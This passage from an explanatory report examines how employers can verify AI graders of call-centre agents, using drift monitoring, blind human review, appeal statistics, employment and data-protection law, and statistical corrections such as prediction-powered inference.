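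Suppose true agreement falls to 80 per cent, which doubles the error rate. The chance of 13 or fewer agreements is then 8.7 per cent a week, so the alarm takes an average of 1 / 0.087, or about 11.5, weeks to go off. With 100 calls a week, the limit is 81 per cent and the chance of 80 or fewer agreements is 54 per cent, so the average wait is about 1.9 weeks.

| Calls rechecked each week | Alarm if they agree on | Average wait after a fall to 80% | Average time between false alarms |
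|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 13 or fewer | 11.5 weeks | 8 years |
| 50 | 38 or fewer | 3.5 weeks | 6 years |
| 100 | 80 or fewer | 1.9 weeks | 10 years |
| 20, with a limit of two standard deviations | 15 or fewer | 2.7 weeks | 23 weeks |

The call centre in the running example takes about 2,300 calls a week, so the fall would add about 230 wrong grades a week on a single criterion. By the time the alarm went off, there would be about 2,600 extra wrong grades with 20 rechecks a week, or about 430 with 100. The tighter limit in the last row is a cheap alternative if the employer can tolerate about two false alarms a year. But with 50 criteria, each with its own chart, even the three-standard-deviation limit would produce a false alarm about every nine weeks if people rechecked 20 calls a week.

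Agreement is a poor warning sign that an AI has started missing rare violations. If the AI stopped catching misleading statements altogether, while still wrongly flagging 10 per cent of compliant calls, agreement would fall only from 90 to 86.4 per cent. Even with 100 rechecks a week, the alarm would take about 21 weeks on average to go off.

ETS researchers have used similar methods on both human raters and scoring software. *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters* (Wang and von Davier, 2014) proposes ways to monitor human and automated essay scores. *Monitoring the Performance of Human and Automated Scores for Spoken Responses* (Wang, Zechner and Sun, 2018) applies control charts to speaking tests.

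A control chart needs wide limits because each repeated test adds another chance of a false alarm. An employer who ran an ordinary significance test every week, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm each time, would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a common test of this kind, repeated whenever new data arrived, raised false alarms in 75 per cent of simulations in which nothing had changed.

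### Hidden cases and fixed sets

A weekly chart can show that something has changed but not what. Li's solution is to hide cases with fixed human grades among the new calls. These cases stay the same, so any change in the AI's grades for them must come from the AI. If agreement between the AI and human grades falls on both the new calls and the hidden cases, the AI is the likely cause. If it falls only on the new calls, the likely cause is a change in the calls, the workers or the supervisors.

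Li tested the method on chatbot answers. It correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs in which one Gemini model replaced another, and in 110 of 120 runs in which a stricter prompt had also distorted the ordinary scores.

Hidden cases can also help when real violations are rare. If an employer adds 20 known violations a week, the control chart can directly track the share the grader catches, and it would trigger an alarm in the first week if the grader stopped catching them. Supervisors can receive hidden cases too, which would show whether their own standard has changed.

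When an employer knows that the model is about to change, it can get a clearer comparison by having the old and new versions grade the same fixed set of cases, so that differences in difficulty between samples don't affect the result. In Sunkavalli's study, regrading 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. The difference between two versions' scores had a standard deviation of at least 47 points across essays, so the average difference over 20 essays had a standard error of at least 10.5 points, too large to detect a 19-point shift reliably.

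For yes-or-no grades, the employer should compare the totals and also count the individual verdicts that changed. If a new model removes flags from five agents and flags five others, the total is the same but ten agents have a different grade.

Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 test gradings before a new model scores anything that matters. In their study, that was enough to distinguish a uniform shift in scores from a changed ranking or a collapse into identical scores. They also show that an unusual test set can mislead, since Gemma's shift towards strictness was nearly three times as large on their specially chosen proposals as on the wider pool.

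| What changed | Weekly recheck of new calls | Hidden known cases | Regrading a fixed set after announced updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, with notice | Detects it, often slowly | Detect it | Detects it |
| Model, without notice | Detects it, often slowly | Detect it | Misses it |
| Criteria | Detects it, often slowly | Detect it | Misses it unless the employer also regrades after edits |
| Mix of calls | Detects it if agreement falls | Miss it | Misses it |
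| Workers' behaviour | Detects it only if people notice the trick | Miss it | Misses it |
| Supervisors' standard | Detects it, but it can look like AI drift | Detect it only if supervisors grade them too | Misses it |

Kaizo recommends repeating the full check every quarter, and immediately after any change to the model, the criteria, a relevant policy, or the channels or languages covered. It admits that the quarterly interval is a judgement call. It also advises keeping the original set for comparison and replacing part of it each time so that it still resembles current calls.

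Even the reference grades can go out of date. If the company abolishes its cancellation fee, an agent who mentions the fee in an old recording was right at the time but would be wrong today. A grader that correctly applies the new policy will disagree with the old reference grade and appear to have become less accurate.

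## Whether human review and appeals catch the errors

An employer that doesn't know how accurate its grader is, at launch or a year later, can still say that people will catch the mistakes. Co-op gave a similar reply when it told critics that its tool doesn't make decisions. If a manager decides and the worker can object, a weak spot check seems to matter less.

"Human review" can mean several things, each of which catches different errors. A manager may read the AI's grade and then accept or change it. A reviewer may grade the call without seeing the AI's grade. Or someone may look at the call again because the worker appealed.

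### When the manager sees the grade first

People who see an AI's answer tend to move towards it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 people who labelled the themes in quotes from community conversations. Five people labelled each quote. Among people who worked unaided, the majority chose only 40 per cent of GPT-4's labels. When others saw those labels as suggestions, the majority chose 81 to 87 per cent of them. The suggestions didn't make people faster but did make them feel more confident.

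The researchers then measured GPT-4's accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of the AI's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 when compared with people who had worked unaided and 0.79 when compared with people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same. Genesys's spot check, in which an evaluator corrects a form the AI has already filled in, could exaggerate accuracy in the same way.

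The labels had no clearly right answers, so GPT-4 may sometimes have pointed out a theme that people had overlooked. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, instead used reasoning problems with known answers. They gave people an optional chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. In an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

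Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by an AI's errors, but many still are. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The experimenters had made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and a successful spot check might similarly lead supervisors to trust an AI grader.

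Managers may also miss a bias that no single decision reveals. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five about equally qualified job candidates for interview. People who saw no AI recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people chose that group up to 90 per cent of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor. Each choice was defensible on its own. A supervisor could likewise defend each marginal empathy grade for an agent whose accent the AI marks down.

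### Errors that need knowledge of the rules

How often reviewers notice an error depends heavily on what kind of error it is. In an experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted the errors themselves:

| Error in the AI's figure | Share of reviewers who caught it |
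|---|---:|
| Misspelt number, such as two swapped digits | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

Every screen showed the rules at the bottom. A supervisor checking "the agent did not mislead the customer" has a similar task, because the transcript may look fine until someone compares it with the fee policy. Supervisors know their policies better than these reviewers knew emissions accounting, so they would probably do better than 31 per cent.

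Some obvious remedies did little. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers had no clear effect. When reviewers had to supply the correct figure before rejecting the AI's, they rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer right ones, and overall accuracy barely changed. Software that lets a manager accept a grade with one click but asks for a written reason to change it creates the same incentive to agree. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures.

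Feedback may work better than money alone. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, half the participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 per cent for the others, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Managers rarely find out which of the grades they approved were wrong.

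### Overruling the AI without improving it

People don't always defer to algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive algorithmic risk assessments, finds no evidence that judges rely too much on the assessments. In one study it covers, the recommendations had less influence over time.

But a manager who often overrules an AI isn't necessarily catching its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received AI advice that was wrong in a quarter of trials. They overruled correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent. Their review made the results worse, because they were right in at most 64 per cent of trials (75 − 20.8 + 9.7), compared with 75 per cent for the AI alone. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed the AI but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

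In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found something similar among 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose between pairs of applicants. Some had advice from an AI that used gender and nationality, others had advice from an AI that ignored both, and they knew which kind they had. They followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whichever AI it came from, so they weren't accepting it automatically, but their oversight didn't prevent the first AI's discrimination. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A manager with a sales target may also put the company's interests first.

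If managers in the running example overrule flags as often as people overruled advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, they cancel 39 per cent of the 960 false flags and 28 per cent of the 360 correct ones. That leaves 588 false flags and 260 correct ones, so precision rises only from 27 to 31 per cent. With Shaw and Nave's figures, it rises to 30 per cent. The participants in these studies weren't supervisors grading calls, and good supervisors could do much better, but an employer can't assume they do just because a manager clicked "approve".

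### Grading blind

A reviewer who hasn't seen the AI's grade can't defer to it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's answers to difficult questions adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. People who worked on parts of each question without seeing the model's answers were less prone to this. But on questions the model had answered correctly, they did 25 percentage points worse than people who saw its answers.

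An employer can get some of both benefits by having the person and the AI grade separately and then combining the results. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent judgements gives more accurate decisions than showing people the AI's advice.

Suppose that blind reviewers in the running example are also right on 90 per cent of calls, that their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and that a flag counts only if both agree:

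| Review of the 1,320 flags | False flags left | Correct flags left | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No review | 960 | 360 | 27% |
| Manager sees the grade, overruling as in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 588 | 260 | 31% |
| Manager sees the grade, overruling as in Shaw and Nave | 766 | 334 | 30% |
| Blind reviewer | 96 | 324 | 77% |

The last row is optimistic, because a faulty transcript can mislead both the reviewer and the AI. Even at 77 per cent, nearly a quarter of the remaining flags are false.

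Blind review also requires the employer to mix in calls that the AI passed. If supervisors receive only flagged calls, they know what the AI decided about every one, even when its score is hidden. Adding an equal number of passed calls would bring the total to 2,640 a month, more than a quarter of the call centre's calls. Most employers would have to reserve blind review for flags that could lead to a penalty.

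*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that managers who have to see the AI's grade record their own judgement before it appears, and give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing. It also suggests auditing some of the cases in which they agreed. Even Jacqueline Schafer, chief executive of Clearbrief, which sells AI software for workplace investigations, doesn't want AI to make the first judgement about misconduct. "It creates a risk that we will be influenced by the AI's suggestion," she said in SHRM's *The Human Oversight Imperative*.

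### Why a low appeal rate proves little

Workers who appeal were on the call and have a reason to look for mistakes. Employers may therefore treat a low appeal rate as a sign of accuracy, assuming that if workers contest only 2 per cent of flags, they accept the rest.

In the running example, an appeal rate of 2 per cent means about 26 appeals from 1,320 flags. Suppose agents find out about only 384 of the 960 false flags, because the rest are reported only as part of a monthly average. Agents have taken hundreds of calls since, so they remember enough to be sure that the AI was wrong in only 96 of those 384 cases, and they decide that 26 are worth appealing. The employer can then truthfully report that 98 per cent of flags went unchallenged, although 73 per cent of all flags were false.

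The same appeal rate is possible with a much better grader. Suppose another call centre's AI issues 360 correct flags and only 40 false ones, and its agents find appealing easier, so they contest eight of the 40:

| | First call centre | Second call centre |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct flags | 360 | 360 |
| False flags | 960 | 40 |
| Appeals | 26 | 8 |
| Appeals as a share of flags | 2% | 2% |
| Precision | 27% | 90% |

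The share of appeals that succeed doesn't measure accuracy either. Workers tend to contest the flags they are most sure are wrong, so the other flags could be right even if every appeal succeeded. A low success rate could mean that managers side with the AI. If the person hearing the 26 appeals sees the original grade and overrules wrong grades 39 per cent of the time, about ten appeals succeed, and the employer overturns less than 1 per cent of its flags.

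Workers can have good reasons not to appeal. If a flag costs £10 and an appeal has a 39 per cent chance of success, appealing is worth less than £4 on average, which hardly pays for half an hour of a worker's time. Someone on a temporary contract may also worry about seeming difficult. In some of the call centres that Pannini and Benassi studied, a review was hard to get.

Some workers may not resent harsh grades from an AI. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), human managers gave the top rating, "advanced", in 46 per cent of their evaluations, while two AI systems each gave it in 1 per cent. The AI systems also paid workers less, but the workers tolerated the lower pay and stayed motivated.

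Appeals don't catch missed violations, because an agent who misled a customer and got a pass has no reason to complain, and the customer never sees the grade. The 40 violations that the AI misses each month would therefore produce no appeals, even if the number rose to 400. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, makes the general point that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. An appeals system sends them only the grades that workers see, dislike and dare to contest.

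### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main laws on AI grading in the EU, Britain and the United States deal mostly with notice, explanations and human involvement. None of them sets a minimum accuracy for a grader or a minimum number of cases to test it on.

The EU's AI Act classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. The provider must ensure an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions. The employer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

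The Act's article on human oversight requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on an AI's output. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this into practical questions for employers, such as whether more than one person oversees each case. Awareness alone may not be enough, since some people in Wilson and colleagues' experiment followed recommendations they thought were poor. Another weakness, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), is that overseers seem to be responsible for checking accuracy against the level the provider expects. If the provider promises little, its system can easily pass that check, although overseers must also protect workers' fundamental rights.

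Since February 2025, the EU has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as voices or faces, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban doesn't cover inferring emotions from written text. Employers can therefore probably still use AI to score empathy from transcripts, but they can't use it to detect anger in an agent's voice.

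The EU's Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Workers can ask the platform to explain or review any decision that an automated system takes or supports. The platform must reply to a review request in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. A person must make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account. These rights don't extend to call-centre staff who don't work through a platform.

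Data protection law covers both groups. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the decision. Dismissal would count as a significant effect, but a coaching tip almost certainly wouldn't.

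An employer might try to avoid Article 22 by having a manager approve each decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in the Schufa case (2023), which *Better together* cites for the link between fairness and human intervention. The court held that when one company calculates a credit score and a lender relies heavily on it, calculating the score can itself be an automated decision. A court could apply the same reasoning to a vendor's quality score that managers nearly always follow, though that would extend the ruling.

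In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic and treated most of the disputed deactivations as automated decisions. In a parallel case against the taxi platform Ola, it reached similar conclusions about automated scores, including one for the probability of fraud. The court ordered the companies to give drivers information about how the systems reached their results. Both cases concerned access to information, so the court did not need to decide how accurate fraud detection must be.

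Britain has no AI-specific law, as Pannini and Benassi note, and relies on existing regulators and general principles. Its data protection rules, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote, let employers make more kinds of automated decisions than EU rules do. When employers make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, they must still tell the person about it and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Employment law adds a safeguard that applies whether a person or an AI did the grading. Under the code of practice from Acas, the public body for workplace disputes, employers should investigate, hear the employee's side and allow an appeal before closing a disciplinary case. An employer that ignores the code risks losing an unfair dismissal claim and paying up to 25 per cent more in compensation.

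American rules vary by state and city. From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will apply to automated decisions about pay, promotion and dismissal. Covered businesses will have to notify workers, explain decisions on request and let workers opt out. In many cases, businesses can offer an appeal to a person instead of the opt-out. The rules exempt decisions in which a person knows how to interpret the output, considers other information and has the authority to change the result. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as discipline and dismissal. It also bans discriminatory uses, but gives workers no right to a review.

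New York City requires a yearly bias audit of some automated hiring and promotion tools. Scherer (2023), in *Employment Law Issues with Artificial Intelligence*, dismissed that law as very narrow because it applies only to tools that effectively replace human decisions. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, would let people get an explanation of an adverse employment decision and appeal it, with human review where feasible. Legislators later postponed the act and reopened its terms, so employers there need to check the current version. The No Robot Bosses Act, a federal bill from 2023, also included a right to appeal, but that Congress didn't pass it.

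| Law | Right to an explanation | Right to human review |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for significant decisions | Employer must provide oversight, but workers get no appeal |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Yes | Yes, on request |
| EU GDPR | Yes, for solely automated decisions | Yes, for most of the same decisions |
| UK data protection law | Information about the decision | Yes, for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement |
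| California, from January 2027 | Yes, for decisions without real human involvement | Sometimes, as an alternative to opting out |
| Illinois | Notice only | No |
| New York City | Notice only | No |

Most of these rules depend on whether a person took part, which a company can document more easily than whether that person caught any errors. A manager in the EU who looks at other evidence and often overrules the AI would probably satisfy Article 22, even if that manager made the decisions worse, as the people in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did.

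### Correcting one wrong grade

Lawmakers still have good reason to care about appeals. A worker facing a warning needs one particular call to be judged correctly, and a high average accuracy doesn't guarantee that. In the running example, a grader that was right on 99.2 per cent of calls could still issue about 40 false flags a month, and improving its average further would not help an agent who had already received one.

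The agent may also know something that neither the AI nor a supervisor could find in the transcript. Suppose an agent tells a customer that there is no cancellation fee. The price list shows a £25 fee, so the AI flags the statement and a careful reviewer agrees. But the agent's team leader had waived the fee that morning after an earlier complaint. The agent can correct the flag in one sentence by mentioning the waiver, which a larger spot check or a better model would still have missed because it wasn't in the data.

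Appeals can also reveal faults in the grader, but they are not a random sample of its grades. The number of appeals that succeed because of a real mistake is only a minimum count of the grader's errors, and a lack of appeals does not show that the grader is accurate. If five agents with the same accent win appeals about the same criterion, the employer has found a pattern that a spot check of 50 calls would probably have missed.

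One objection to appeals is that they make workers do the employer's quality control, unpaid and after the harm is done. How serious this problem is depends largely on the procedure. Agents can contest far more false flags if the employer tells them about each flag that counts, attaches the recording and asks for their side before any penalty. The person who hears the appeal should listen to the call before seeing the AI's grade. Under those conditions, appeals strongly protect wrongly accused workers, but they don't help the customers whom agents misled on the 40 calls that the AI passed.

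## How to design a check that supports the decision

A typical spot check compares AI and human grades on 50 random calls before anyone asks what the employer may do with the result. The employer learns more from the same amount of work if it first identifies the decision the check will inform. If the decision is whether a flag should ever cost an agent money, reviewers need to check flagged calls. Estimating how many misled customers the AI misses requires checking the calls it passed, which takes far more work.

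### Thirty flags

In the running example, 50 random calls contain only six or seven flags for misleading a customer, and collecting 30 flags would take about 227 random calls. But the software already lists the month's 1,320 flags, so the employer can draw 30 of them at random and have people grade those calls again.

Suppose they uphold eight. The Wilson interval for the precision of the flags then runs from about 14 to 44 per cent. Even at the top of that range most flags would be false, so the employer doesn't need to check more calls to rule out using them for discipline. The same result supports using them for coaching. With the invented costs used earlier, dismissal was justified only if a flag was at least 77 per cent likely to be right, but coaching needed only 5 per cent, and the whole interval lies between those two thresholds.

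The human graders shouldn't know which calls the AI flagged, so the employer should mix in about 30 that the AI passed, for a total of about 60. MaxContact's *Make Call Reviews Faster, Fairer and Evidence-Backed* says that scoring one call by hand takes 30 minutes, and EvaluAgent, another software company, mentions 25. At 30 minutes each, 60 calls take 30 hours.

Approving a grader for use in discipline requires checking more of its calls than rejecting one does. An employer that wants to show that at least 90 per cent of flags are right needs to check roughly 150 of them if the true figure is about 95 per cent. If 143 of the 150 are upheld, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 91 to 98 per cent.

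### Looking for missed violations

The AI in the running example passes 8,680 calls a month, and 40 of them contain violations. A random sample of 400 unflagged calls would include about two of those 40. If graders find exactly two, the month's total of missed violations could be anywhere from about 12 to 157. Even if the employer knew that exactly 360 flags were correct, the AI's catch rate could be anywhere from 70 to 97 per cent, which is a wide range after 200 hours of listening.

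Human mistakes make the task harder. A grader who is right on 90 per cent of calls would mark about 40 of the 400 as violations, and only about two of those would be real. If two people grade each call independently and a third, equally accurate, settles their disagreements, about 13 calls would still be marked as violations, most of them wrongly. Someone then has to compare each one with the price list. Human mistakes distort a check of flagged calls much less, because real violations are far more common among them. The same grader working alone would uphold nine or ten of 30 flags when eight are correct.

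The employer is more likely to find missed violations if it samples the kinds of calls where they tend to occur. If only 2,000 of the passed calls mention a fee, and all 40 missed violations are among them, a sample of 400 from that group would contain about eight. The employer should still check some of the other calls, in case agents mislead customers about something else.

### How lawyers check discarded documents

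Lawyers in American lawsuits face a similar problem. One side must hand over the relevant documents from a collection that may run to millions, and often uses software to sort them. The other side worries that the software discarded relevant documents. Some courts have set out in detail how to check.

*Validation Protocol Order* (2020), issued by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia in an antitrust case brought by peanut farmers, requires a random sample of 300 documents marked relevant and up to 2,500 marked irrelevant. An expert grades them in one mixed set without knowing how each was marked. The same procedure applies whether software or people sorted the documents.

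The order then estimates recall, or the catch rate. Applied to the call centre, the calculation would look like this:

- Graders uphold 82 of 300 flags, so about 1,320 × 82 / 300 = 361 of the month's flags are correct.
- They find 12 violations in 2,500 passed calls, so the AI missed about 8,680 × 12 / 2,500 = 42.
- Estimated recall is 361 / (361 + 42), or about 90 per cent.

The court treats recall of 70 to 80 per cent as consistent with an adequate review, but not as proof of one, because the contents of the missed documents also matter. The other side receives the results for every sampled document, and any relevant documents the review missed, unless they are privileged. An employer could similarly give a union the results of its check, including the calls the AI graded wrongly, with customers' details removed.

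Other protocols are similar. *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in this work, describes a 2018 case about chicken prices. The mixed set in that case had 500 documents a human reviewer had marked relevant, 500 marked irrelevant and 2,000 nobody had reviewed. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes an agreement on using generative AI to review documents in a lawsuit against the chip company Cerebras. The parties must disclose their prompts and report any later change within three business days. They must also sample the discarded documents with a margin of error of 2 percentage points, which takes about 2,400 documents on the most cautious assumption.

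The Cerebras agreement expects no more than 3 per cent of discarded documents to be relevant (lawyers call this share the elusion rate). That limit would be far too high for the call centre. If 3 per cent of the 8,680 calls the AI passed contained violations, it would have missed 260 of the month's 400. In a document review with 7,500 discarded documents, the same rate would mean missing only 225 of 2,500 relevant ones. An employer that borrows the legal method therefore has to set its own limit.

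The check also has to sample both flagged and passed calls. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that checking only discarded documents can overstate recall. An employer that checked only passed calls and assumed that all 1,320 flags were correct would calculate a catch rate of 97 per cent, when the true rate is 90 per cent.

Legal practice isn't uniformly strict. *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes a case in which a court declined to make LinkedIn disclose its number of reviewers or its elusion estimates (the share of discarded documents that were relevant), partly because the other side had not identified a specific deficiency. Software defaults can also undermine a blind check. Relativity's widely used document-review software shows reviewers the AI's predictions unless someone switches them off. Its guide,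 *Setting up aiR for Review prompt criteria validation*, suggests a sample of 1,000 and warns that seeing the predictions may bias reviewers towards agreeing with them.

The default of 1,000 assumes that a quarter of the documents are relevant, so the sample contains about 250 relevant documents. A thousand random calls from the running example would contain only 40 violations. If the AI caught 36 of them, the interval for its catch rate would run from 77 to 96 per cent.

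### Correcting an average

Sometimes an employer only needs to know how many calls were bad, not which ones. The AI flags 13.2 per cent of calls as bad when the true rate is 4 per cent, but the employer can correct that estimate with a small set of human grades.

After the usual spot check, nobody uses the human grades again. Kim proposes keeping them in the calculation. The AI grades every call, people grade a random subset, and a method called the doubly robust estimator combines the two:

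estimated rate = (sum of predicted human grades for all calls + sum of (human grade − predicted grade) / π for the human-graded calls) / number of calls

A violation counts as 1 and a compliant call as 0. The symbol π is the chance that a particular call was selected for human grading. Dividing by π lets each human-graded call represent all the similar calls that nobody checked.

The samples from earlier in this section show how it works. Counting every flag as right gives 1,320 violations. People checked 30 flags and found 22 wrong. Each checked flag stands for 1,320 / 30 = 44 flags, so the estimate falls by 22 × 44 = 968, to 352. They also checked 400 passed calls and found two violations. Each checked call stands for 8,680 / 400 = 21.7 passed calls, so the estimate rises by 2 × 21.7 ≈ 43, to 395 violations, or 4.0 per cent of calls.

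The method is called doubly robust because it works if either the predictions or the selection chances are right. An employer that draws its samples at random knows the selection chances exactly, so inaccurate AI grades can't bias the estimate, although they can make it less precise.

Prediction-powered inference is a closely related method. In its simplest form, people grade a plain random sample, and the employer subtracts the AI's average error on that sample:

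corrected rate = AI's rate on the other calls − (AI's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

If the AI flags 66 of 500 sampled calls (13.2 per cent) and people find violations in 20, the AI overstates the violation rate by 9.2 percentage points. Subtracting that error from the AI's rate gives a corrected rate of 4.0 per cent. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes this approach as accepting and correcting for an AI grader's bias instead of trying to build an unbiased grader.

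A poor grader can make this simple version less precise than the human grades alone. A tuned version avoids most of that risk by giving the AI less weight:

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (AI's rate on the other calls − AI's rate in the sample)

The weight λ is near 0 for a useless grader and near 1 for an excellent one. In the running example, the best value is about 0.25. Suppose people find violations in 22 of the 500 sampled calls, or 4.4 per cent, and the AI flags 15.0 per cent of the sample but only 13.1 per cent of the other calls. The sample probably contained a higher share of bad calls than the rest, so the formula lowers the estimate to 4.4 + 0.25 × (13.1 − 15.0), or about 3.9 per cent.

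Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods with the Rogan-Gladen correction, which researchers have long used for imperfect medical tests. It works backwards from the test's catch rate and false-alarm rate. Their formulas give the following results for the running example, with 500 human grades:

| Method | Average estimate | Approximate 95% margin |
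|---|---:|---:|
| AI grades only, uncorrected | 13.2% | ±0.7 points |
| Human grades only | 4.0% | ±1.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 4.0% | ±3.4 points |
| Simple prediction-powered inference | 4.0% | ±2.7 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 4.0% | ±1.5 points |

The uncorrected AI figure has the narrowest margin and is the only one that is wrong on average. The tuned method is the best of the five, but with this grader it is only slightly better than ignoring the AI.

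### How many human grades the AI replaces

The saving depends on how well the AI's grades predict human ones. Kim measures this with the squared correlation, r², which is 0 if the AI's grades are useless for prediction and 1 if they predict human grades perfectly. If n* is the number of human grades an employer would need without the AI, and N is the number of calls the AI grades, the number of human grades it needs with the AI is

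n = N × (1 − r²) / (N / n* − r²)

In Kim's main example, the employer wants the precision of 200 human grades, r² is 0.70 and the AI grades 2,000 items. The employer then needs 2,000 × 0.30 / (10 − 0.70), or 65, human grades. Having the AI grade more items reduces that number only a little, because the number of human grades can't fall below n* × (1 − r²), which is 60 here.

| Items the AI grades | Human grades needed if r² = 0.21 | If r² = 0.40 | If r² = 0.70 |
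|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 | 177 | 150 | 93 |
| 2,000 | 162 | 125 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 159 | 121 | 61 |
| No limit | 158 | 120 | 60 |

The first column of results is close to the running example. For yes-or-no grades, the correlation is

r = (share of calls both flag − product of their flag rates) / √(product of both flag rates and both pass rates)

Perfect human graders flag 4 per cent of calls, the AI flags 13.2 per cent, and both flag 3.6 per cent. The correlation between the human and AI flags is therefore r = 0.46, which gives r² = 0.21. So even if this AI graded an unlimited number of calls, it would replace only about a fifth of the human grades.

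An employer can also save work by having people grade more of the items that the AI grades least well. Kim gives an example with two kinds of item, 500 of each, where r² is 0.8 for the first kind and 0.3 for the second. The smallest number of human grades that matches 200 human grades alone is 94, with 33 for the first kind and 61 for the second. A design that concentrates on the kind the AI handles well needs 195. But the best split saves at most about 13 per cent in Kim's examples compared with sampling both kinds at the same rate, so a small employer can reasonably skip this refinement.

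The formula needs a value for r² before the main check begins, and a small pilot can give a badly wrong estimate. The three possible results of a 50-call check shown earlier, each with 45 agreements and two real violations, give r² values of 0.26, 0.07 and 0.00. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low r². The method also treats human grades as correct, so any mistakes the supervisors share carry over into its results.

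### False differences between teams

Uncorrected AI grades are especially risky for comparing teams. The false difference in Arawjo's demonstration came from 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained human raters had scored all the essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics. Six AI models then graded the essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. In a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the AI average agreed fairly well with the human scores (weighted kappa of 0.66).

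Yet a standard test on the AI scores showed a significant difference between topics, with a p-value of 0.0002. The models had scored essays about being busy slightly too high and those about distance learning slightly too low. Across 860 essays, that small bias looked like a real difference. Prediction-powered inference, which used the same 30 human grades per topic to correct for the bias, showed no significant difference. Arawjo repeated the analysis 300 times with different essays in the human-graded sample. The corrected method gave a false positive in 3.7 per cent of the repetitions, and the uncorrected method gave one every time.

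Higher agreement doesn't reliably prevent false findings. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scales, they were most common when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90. One likely reason is that even a small bias stands out when a grader has little random error. For yes-or-no grades, a higher kappa did reduce the risk, but false findings could still occur about 37 per cent of the time at a kappa of 0.81.

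A grader's bias can also hide a real improvement. In a simulated example, new instructions made an AI writing tool's feedback better but shorter. The grader preferred long answers, so its scores did not change. After a correction based on 15 human grades per version, the new version was ahead by 1.4 points out of 25. With a similar grader, a call centre that trains agents to explain fees more briefly could abandon training that works.

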